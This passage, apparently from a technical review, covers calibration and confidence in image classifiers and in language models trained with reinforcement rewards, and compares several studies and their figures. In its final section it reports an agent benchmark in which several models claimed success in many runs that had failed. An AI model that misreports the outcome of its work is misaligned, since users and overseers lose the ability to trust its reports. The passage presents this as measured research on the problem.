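With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could classify 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate. With their ordinary confidence scores, ViT-L/16-384 could classify 61.9% and ViT-B/32-SAM 36.2% at the same error rate. The EfficientNet's logits contained useful information about which predictions to trust, but the softmax had obscured it. Changing the score noticeably helped 58 of the 84 models. After the change, the models ranked almost the same by selective performance as by accuracy, so much of the apparent trade-off between the two came from a poor choice of confidence score.

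Cattelan and Silva found that models with very high confidence tended to rank their errors well, while the models that gained most from the repair had more moderate confidence. They had expected overconfidence to be the cause of poor ranking. A 1,000-class example shows how low confidence can put predictions in the wrong order. Suppose one image has a logit of 6 for its top class and 0 for each of the other 999. The top class is far ahead, but the small contributions of the others add up, so its probability is only 0.29. Another image has a logit of 6 for its top class, 5.8 for a rival and −3 for each of the remaining 998. Its top class gets a probability of 0.51 despite the near-tie. A temperature of 0.5 reverses the order, giving 0.99 to the clear case and 0.60 to the near-tie.

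The results of Galil and colleagues fit this account. In their study, temperature scaling usually improved AUROC. The models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, and AUROC fell more often in models with a temperature above 1.

The temperature that calibrates a network best may be a poor choice for ranking its predictions. Cattelan and Silva used a measure of ranking error that is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL started at 0.44. Fitting the temperature to minimise log loss, the usual method, lowered this to 0.35, while fitting it for selective prediction lowered it to 0.20. Conversely, a version of their method that still produced probabilities improved calibration little and sometimes made it worse.

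The researchers suggest label smoothing and mixup as plausible causes of the low confidence, since both train the network on softened labels. They did not retrain any network to check this.

### The inverse relation in six models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reported that accuracy and calibration had diverged again. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Two other recent models, BEiT and EVA, also had high accuracy but poor calibration.

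Unlike the networks of 2017, which were overconfident, the three recent models were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%, nine percentage points below its accuracy. A user who relied on that confidence to decide which answers to check would check too many.

Hekler and colleagues describe this as a growing trade-off, but the inverse relation is based on six models, three recent and three older. It held whether they measured calibration with 15, 25 or 50 bins. However, the recent and older models differ in architecture, pretraining and training recipe as well as accuracy. Among the 523 classifiers in the earlier study, accuracy and ECE were nearly unrelated. The six models are therefore better evidence about the effects of some recent training methods than about the effect of accuracy itself.

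Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 and the older transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. ConvNeXt, the more accurate of the two, was then also slightly better calibrated. The scaling hardly helped the Swin Transformer, another of the older models.

How can recent training turn overconfidence into underconfidence? The average gap between confidence and accuracy on test images has two parts:

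confidence − test accuracy = (confidence − training accuracy) + (training accuracy − test accuracy)

The second part is normally positive, because a network does better on images it has trained on. Ordinary log loss pushes confidence towards the training accuracy, which keeps the first part small, so the total is positive and the network is overconfident. Pretraining can shrink the second part by giving the network general features to start from, so it relies less on memorising the training set. Cropping, recolouring or otherwise altering the images during training also makes memorising harder.

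Label smoothing makes the first part negative. Suppose the target for the labelled class is 0.9. If an image of a given kind shows a cat with probability q, the average target for "cat" is almost exactly 0.9q, and log loss is lowest when the network outputs that average. A network that learned this perfectly would give a confidence of about 0.86 for answers that are right 95% of the time. Mixup and CutMix can have a similar effect, because the network learns how uncertain to be on blended images and is then tested on whole photographs, which are easier.

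The sign of the error depends on which part is larger in magnitude. Suppose a network has a training accuracy of 90% on altered images, a test accuracy of 86% and an average test confidence of 77%. The first part is −13 points and the second is 4, so the network is underconfident by 9 points. Weaker smoothing or more memorising could raise the total to zero or above without changing test accuracy.

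This account is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing one factor at a time. Hekler and colleagues say that doing so would require large-scale training beyond the scope of their work. Pretraining alone cannot explain their result, because the older vision transformer was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet.

### Corrupted images

Hekler and colleagues then applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, to the ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The older models became less accurate and worse calibrated as severity rose. The recent ones also became less accurate, but their ECE fell.

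Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which narrows the gap between them in an underconfident network. The lower ECE here therefore doesn't mean that the networks had become more reliable. For example, a network with 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on clean images might have 70% accuracy and 68% confidence on corrupted ones. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because the network's confidence was too low on clean images and then fell too little on corrupted ones, and these two errors partly cancel.

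The same cancellation explains how temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Scaling fitted on clean images might raise the network's confidence to 86% on those images and 77% on corrupted ones. The network would then be overconfident by 7 points on the corrupted images, where it was off by only 2 before scaling. Something similar happened to EVA, a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. The three other post-hoc methods in the study also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels.

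Post-hoc calibration fitted on clean images could also worsen calibration under natural shifts. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of 10,000 photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. Post-hoc calibration left EVA worse calibrated even on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Even so, the recent models had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones did, including under severe shifts.

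Cattelan and Silva's ranking repair held up better. They fitted it on clean images, and its gains over ordinary confidence were about as large on ImageNet-V2. They also tested a 50-layer ResNet whose accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean images to 58.9% at the second level of corruption. The network could get back to 80.8% by answering only 52.3% of the corrupted images when it used ordinary confidence, or 58.6% when it used the repaired score. But an engineer would need labelled corrupted images to find the right threshold.

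### Medical images

Hospitals rarely have a million labelled images, so engineers usually take a network trained on ImageNet and continue its training on a small medical collection. Hekler and colleagues did this with a ResNet, a vision transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four datasets:

- 780 breast ultrasound images, benign or malignant
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions of seven types
- 109,309 retinal scans in four classes
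- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia

The inverse relation disappeared on all four datasets, where the two convolutional networks, the ResNet and ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in medical images, but they did not test this explanation. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that ECE fell on corrupted ImageNet photographs because the networks had trained on vast amounts of similar data, not because of their architecture. The comparison supports this inference, since the same architectures behaved differently after the medical training.

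Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, ran more than 1,638 experiments on vision-language models for retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. These models learn from images and their accompanying text, and classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. CLIP is a widely used general model of this kind, and its calibration on ordinary photographs is disputed. Galil and colleagues found that the best CLIP model had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the classifiers they tested, but that model had an extra layer trained on ImageNet labels. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, LeVine and colleagues found CLIP miscalibrated without such training.

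Most of the medical experiments used prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a small set of numbers that replace words in the descriptions. For each combination of model and calibration method, Sharifdeen and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets. Higher accuracy often went with lower ECE under temperature scaling and two methods that act during training, but it consistently went with higher ECE under another training method, ECCV_Penalty. They conclude that accuracy and calibration have no universal trade-off. Their chest X-ray correlations add little, because there were so few datasets that the values were exactly 1 or −1.

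They do report a "clear" trade-off among six prompt-tuning methods on retinal photographs, but their figures hardly support it. PromptSRC had an accuracy of about 72% and an ECE of about 11.5%. ProGrad had both the lowest accuracy, about 66%, and the worst calibration, with an ECE of about 23%. Three other methods had an ECE below 5% with accuracies between 68% and 75%, so good calibration required giving up little, if any, accuracy.

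These models were also underconfident, and Sharifdeen and colleagues trace much of this to small margins between the correct class and the other classes. In the CIFAR networks of the previous section, by contrast, growing margins had made confidence too high. To correct the underconfidence, Sharifdeen and colleagues add a training penalty that favours larger margins but limits how much they vary between images. This method gave the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on images like those used for training.

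Calibration methods that ranked well on one dataset did not reliably rank well under distribution shift. For each of 30 combinations of model and dataset, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods by ECE on one dataset and again on a dataset from another source. The mean correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, and they did not agree to a statistically significant degree in any of the 30 comparisons. A hospital therefore has little reason to expect the method that works best on another hospital's images to work best on its own images.

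## Language models trained by reinforcement to answer correctly

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on large amounts of text with log loss, treating each token in the vocabulary as a class. They then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning. Here the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Unlike training with log loss, rewarding good responses does not necessarily push the model's probabilities towards the true ones.

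OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a well-known early example of post-training making calibration worse. On a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training, but the two versions had the same average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested.

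GPT-4's post-training rewarded responses that people preferred, which weren't necessarily correct, and OpenAI published few details, so the example can't show which part of the training worsened its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a smaller model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses with log loss were better calibrated than the third, which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with a loss that doesn't favour true probabilities. This suggests that the choice of loss matters more than post-training itself, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

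### Confidence in token probabilities and in words

OpenAI read GPT-4's confidence from its token probabilities, which is simple when the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of many tokens, and the result depends on wording as well as content. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on the answer being 12 but split it between "12" and "twelve".

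One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. That number is part of the model's text and need not match the token probabilities. A model can write "0.6" when the tokens of its answer have probabilities near 1.

Token probabilities and stated confidence can differ considerably in quality, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights, using five sets of mathematics problems. Before any further training, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.311 and an AUROC of 0.796. Stated confidence was worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.435 and an AUROC of 0.609.

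### Why a reward for correctness raises confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. The studies below mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that response. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

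Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and answer A is right for 60% of them, B for 30% and C for 10%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A, B and C these probabilities. If the model then samples its answers from these probabilities, its expected reward is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If it always answers A, its expected reward is 0.6. RLVR therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is right only 60% of the time.

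The model could be just as accurate without this overconfidence. With the calibrated probabilities, it would also be right 60% of the time if it always gave its most probable answer. Here RLVR changes the weights so that the model almost always gives that answer, but the engineer could have selected it when generating the answer instead.

When a language model is rewarded only for correct answers, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and that declining to answer earns as little as a mistake. Guessing therefore can't lower the expected reward, and it can't lower the expected score on many benchmarks either.

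### Measurements on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also report that the overconfidence error, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

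The test set has only 30 problems. Ma and colleagues had the model answer each one eight times, which reduces the effect of randomness in individual answers but doesn't make the problems more representative. Their detailed results show that 0.312 and 0.362 are averages over all five sets of problems. On AIME 2024 alone, the overconfidence error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

Although the model became more confident over the same training, ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 across the five sets because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The overconfidence error is larger than ECE here, which is possible only if it averages over the overconfident bins alone, so it can rise while ECE falls.

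Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With a confidence of 0.98 and the reported accuracy of 42.5% on AIME 2024, ECE would have to be at least 0.555, but the reported value is 0.370. The confidence and ECE figures must come from different measures of confidence or different test conditions. The reward should increase confidence, as reported, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

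### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which here means minimising log loss on the correct answer. The comparison covers three Qwen3 models and two tasks, everyday reasoning and detecting unsafe prompts. For each task, the models were trained on 500 examples from one dataset and tested on that dataset and a second one. Confidence was the probability of the token that names the chosen option. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, are shown as accuracy/ECE, both in percent.

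| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (not trained on) | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 / 16.8 | 91.6 / 7.2 | 81.8 / 17.3 | 83.6 / 15.5 |
| Supervised | 81.3 / 6.0 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| GRPO | 83.8 / 14.8 | 94.4 / 4.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 86.2 / 13.5 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 82.4 / 10.6 | 95.6 / 1.8 | 88.5 / 7.1 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

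Across all models and datasets, GRPO was about three percentage points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning but much worse calibrated. Its ECE was still slightly lower than the untrained model's, which Yaldiz and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Calculating average confidence gives a result consistent with this explanation. If Qwen3-8B was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 97% before GRPO and 99% after. In this experiment, RLVR mostly left existing overconfidence in place.

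The comparison is confounded because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the supervised models answered immediately. The probability of the answer token was therefore conditioned on written reasoning only for the GRPO models.

In a follow-up, Yaldiz and colleagues had the untrained models write 64 responses to each training question. In at least 94% of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option, the model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token's probability therefore seems to reflect which option the reasoning supported, without any remaining doubt about whether the reasoning was sound.

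This also limits what reinforcement can do. GRPO can only make some of the model's existing responses more probable than others. If nearly all of them have an answer token with a probability close to 1, there are no well-calibrated responses to favour.

One remedy is to leave the answer token out of GRPO and train it with log loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the model's answer if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. This reduced ECE on every dataset, and accuracy usually stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell most on CommonsenseQA with the 4-billion-parameter model, from 81.8% to 79.2%, which is about the same as with supervised fine-tuning.

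The targets themselves still make the model somewhat overconfident. With two options, an answer that is right 80% of the time has an average target of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In general, with K options and a true chance p of being right, the average target is too high by (1 − p)/K. On OpenAI Moderation, where Qwen3-8B chose between "safe" and "unsafe" and was right 88.5% of the time, the predicted gap is about 6 points, and the measured ECE was 7.1. Because the error follows a known formula, post-hoc calibration could probably remove most of it.

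### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Reasoning also changes which questions the confidence can help to answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, a study from July 2026, measured confidence at three stages of solving a mathematics problem. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems:

- a supervised version, which learned from a larger model's correct solutions
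- a GRPO version, which learned from rewards for correct answers
- a distilled version, which wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token

Their confidence score is high when the model concentrates its probability on one next token. They tested how well this score ranked problems or solutions, and did not measure expected calibration error (ECE).

Before a model starts reasoning, its confidence score should be higher on problems it can solve. On this test, the distilled version had an average AUROC of 0.644, the original model 0.594 and the supervised version 0.526. The GRPO version had 0.320, well below chance, so its initial confidence tended to be higher on the problems it would fail.

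The GRPO version had the most useful confidence after the reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model write many solutions to a problem and took the most common answer. They then repeated the vote with only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence. This raised the GRPO version's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised version's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled version's from 58.5% to 53.5%.

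The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, or only three or four of its 30 problems. But accuracy also rose on the 500 problems of MATH500, from 83.2% to 86.7%. After reinforcement, a model's confidence can therefore still be useful for ranking finished solutions, even if it is too high.

The supervised version did best during the reasoning. Stopping its solutions when confidence dropped below a threshold cut the number of tokens to 30% of the original and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. Li and colleagues found that the GRPO version's confidence became informative only after the model had settled on an approach. The distilled version's confidence was useful early, but later it could be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Using confidence only from the informative part of each solution raised the GRPO version's voting accuracy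 to 63.5%.

These results don't contradict those of Yaldiz and colleagues, because calibration and ranking are separate properties, but they show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem. Log loss on a single answer token trains the probability used as the confidence, but log loss on long solutions written by another model trains the model to imitate thousands of tokens, whose probabilities need not match the chance that the final answer is right.

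### Does higher accuracy have to worsen calibration?

Ma and colleagues give two mathematical arguments about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One starts from the expected reward for a question, which is the total probability J that the model gives to correct responses. They claim that any model that maximises J puts all its probability on a single correct response.

The objective J reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the probability is on correct responses, however the model divides it among them. For example, a model that gives each of two correct responses half the time gets the full reward. The proof in the paper's appendix reaches this result before it narrows the set of optimal models to those that give a single response. Maximizing J therefore allows the model to collapse onto one response but doesn't require it.

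Training does tend to concentrate probability on fewer correct responses. If every response has its own logit, and two correct responses have probabilities a and b, following the gradient widens the gap between their logits at a rate proportional to (a − b)(1 − J). The more probable response therefore increases its lead, but more slowly as J approaches 1.

A model that collapsed completely onto a correct response would be right every time, so its certainty would not be overconfidence. Ma and colleagues add that near-certainty can carry over to similar questions on which the response is wrong. This is plausible, because an image classifier's inflated logits carry over to test images in the same way, but the mathematical result doesn't establish it. The example with answers A, B and C gives a firmer reason to expect overconfidence, because the only answer that maximises the reward is wrong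 40% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also make an argument about gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. For one question, let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the model's confidence in the response, between 0 and 1. Accuracy is then J = E[R] and average confidence is C = E[φ]. They assume that the model is overconfident (C > J) and that correct responses tend to have higher confidence. They conclude that the gradient for accuracy points against the gradient for calibration, so a small step towards higher accuracy worsens calibration.

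The calibration loss depends on both C and J, and training changes both. But the paper's formula for the gradient of this loss includes only the change in C and holds the accuracy target fixed. The appendix does the same and cites a third assumption at this step, although it lists only two.

If the loss is the squared error (C − J)² and the target moves, the direction that improves calibration is

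−2(C − J)(∇C − ∇J)

Ma and colleagues compare gradients with the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. Under this metric, the inner product of ∇J with ∇C is Cov(R, φ), and the inner product of ∇J with itself is Var(R). The inner product of the accuracy and calibration directions is therefore

2(C − J) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

For an overconfident model, a conflict would require Cov(R, φ) to exceed Var(R), which is impossible. Because R is 0 or 1, Cov(R, φ) equals Var(R) times the difference between the average confidence of right responses and that of wrong ones. This difference is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every right response has a confidence of 1 and every wrong one a confidence of 0. In that case C = J, so the model isn't overconfident.

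For example, suppose half of the responses to a question are right, with a confidence of 0.9, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.8. Average confidence is 0.85, which exceeds accuracy by 0.35. Moving a tenth of the total probability from right to wrong responses lowers average confidence to 0.84, which appears to be an improvement if the target for confidence stays at 0.5. But accuracy has fallen to 0.4, so the gap has grown to 0.44.

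Like the original proof, this calculation simplifies by assuming that the model can change the probability of each response independently and that the confidence attached to a response is fixed. Real networks use the same weights for every question, so training for accuracy on some questions could still disturb confidence on others. Experiments would need to test whether it does.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

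RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, has the model state a confidence q after its answer and includes q in the reward. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

A correct answer given with 0.9 confidence receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 0.9 confidence but only −0.01 at 0.1 confidence. This scoring might seem to encourage the model to give answers that are sure to be wrong and state a confidence of 0.

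Damani and colleagues prove that such answers don't maximise the reward. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. With calibrated confidence, the lowest expected reward is 0, for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

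Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, although it is also strictly proper. With the best confidence, the expected reward for an answer that has probability p of being correct would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and about −0.19 for one that is right half the time, so the model would earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so the reward for a correct answer can always offset it.

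Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without post-training, on mathematics and on HotpotQA, which contains factual questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that training would include real uncertainty. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a separate confidence model, which read the questions and the RLVR model's responses and learned to predict which responses were correct.

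| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR with separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

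On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, so its stated confidence must have been nearly 1 on almost every question. This explains why its AUROC was at chance. RLCR removed most of the miscalibration, but its accuracy was lower than the RLVR model's by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, and part came from the RLCR model's prompt, which included an instruction to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09.

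The separate confidence model competed strongly with RLCR. RLCR had the better ECE on HotpotQA, but on mathematics the two were equally well calibrated and the separate model was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR matched the separate model's AUROC on mathematics only after a supervised warm-up on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. The separate model also did not change the RLVR model's accuracy, but it requires engineers to train and run two large models.

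RLCR did better on tasks outside the training data. After training on HotpotQA, it had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.24 for the separate model, 0.46 for RLVR and 0.40 for the model before reinforcement. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the separate model. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and Damani and colleagues note that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers. When the training data was mathematics, the supervised warm-up also reduced accuracy on other tasks, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

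### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues got less favourable results when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. On AIME 2024, the RLCR model's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the GRPO model, when both stated a confidence. They attribute the lower accuracy to a conflict between the two parts of the reward.

A combined reward can also interfere with learning in a simpler way. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, but seven state a confidence of 0.9 and one states 0.2. Each of the seven receives a reward of 0.99, and the other receives 0.36. GRPO then gives the last response a negative advantage and lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those of its correct reasoning, even though only the stated confidence was wrong.

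Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which rewards accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on whether the answer is correct. The confidence tokens get an advantage based on how close the stated number is to a target. The target is the average of the share of correct responses in the group and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Both kinds of tokens still train the same weights, so the separation isn't complete.

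On average over the five sets of mathematics problems, the methods compared as follows.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, without stated confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 (token probabilities) |
| GRPO, with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128 and was as accurate as GRPO without a stated confidence. Its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's, so its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained all tokens on a combined signal but kept the rest of DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is better evidence of interference than the gradient argument because it changes only one part of the method.

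The evidence for DCPO comes from such experiments. Ma and colleagues prove that its confidence should be calibrated, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. If six of eight responses are right and the model can't tell which, a stated confidence of 0.875 minimises the average absolute difference, although each response has only a 0.75 chance of being right.

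They also conclude that correcting confidence after RLVR is insufficient, because an observer they added to the GRPO model had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575. That observer was a small three-layer network that saw only token probabilities. Damani and colleagues instead trained a full language model that read the whole response, and it did far better on their own mathematics problems. The result therefore shows only that token probabilities were a poor input.

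### Why the two teams disagree about accuracy

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR, while Ma and colleagues found a clear one. Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. In Ma and colleagues' tests, asking the GRPO model to state a confidence lowered its accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. RLCR was only 0.9 points less accurate on average than GRPO with a stated confidence, and more accurate on three of the five sets, but it was 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO without one. Damani and colleagues asked their RLVR model for a confidence only after it had answered, so their comparison is closer to the one with the larger loss.

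The baseline doesn't explain all of the results. With Qwen3-14B, Ma and colleagues found RLCR less accurate than GRPO on all five sets, by 4.5 points on average. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR was also less accurate on all three programming benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench v5, for example, it scored 26.7% and GRPO scored 32.0%.

The difficulty of the task may matter. Under RLCR, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence q. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, whereas it is always 1 when the reward is for correctness alone. A model that correctly states low confidence on hard problems therefore gets less extra reward for solving them. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this. RLCR beat GRPO with stated confidence on MATH-500, where accuracy was about 90%, and lost to it on both AIME sets, where accuracy was 40% or lower. Damani and colleagues'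 test problems were easier than AIME, with an average accuracy of about 73%.

The training settings also differed. Damani and colleagues used 32 responses per question, while Ma and colleagues used only 8, which made their comparisons within each group noisier. Damani and colleagues also did not divide by the standard deviation.

The starting model is another possible explanation. If all the responses in a group state the same confidence, the Brier score changes the reward of every right response by one amount and that of every wrong response by another. These changes cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so RLCR gives the same advantages as RLVR. The calibration reward therefore has little effect on a model that nearly always states 0.9. This may have happened in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which reports training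 Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward and 32 responses per question. After 437 training steps, average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised fine-tuning alone, from the same starting point, reached an ECE of 0.031. The paper warns that these reinforcement runs were only lightly tuned.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the starting point matters. It added a supervised warm-up called CalibSFT before five reinforcement methods, including RLCR and DCPO. On average, the warm-up lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five without reducing accuracy, and it made the stated confidences less concentrated on a few values. Used alone, the warm-up reduced AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.657 to 0.612.

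Differences in task, model and tuning could therefore explain the disagreement, but no study has varied them one at a time. The loss of accuracy seems to occur under particular training conditions, and hard problems and a combined reward are the most likely causes. DCPO's results suggest that engineers can avoid the loss, but those results come from the team that proposed the method.

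## Scores that hide wrong guesses and inconsistent agents

A language model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Neither accuracy nor a reward for correct answers alone gives credit for this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, that is, state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

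| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors, because it hardly ever declined to answer. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. gpt-5-thinking-mini would be the better choice even if a wrong answer did only a twentieth as much harm as a right answer did good.

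In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated the scoring rule in each question. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, then became the more accurate of the two, so the older model's small lead doesn't mean that it had more knowledge.

Models from 2026 show a similar split when they work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools step by step. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messaging and similar uses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed 83.1% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra completed 81.8%. Sonnet 5 reported success in 94% of its failures, and Terra in 45%. Out of every 100 tasks, Sonnet 5 left about 16 failures that it reported as successes, and Terra about 8.

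Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they claim success after failing. Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both completed 92.4% of the tasks, but Opus 5 claimed success in 85% of its failed runs and Gemini in 51%. Gemini attempted each task only once, so its 51% comes from about 47 failures, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Scoring rules that discourage guessing

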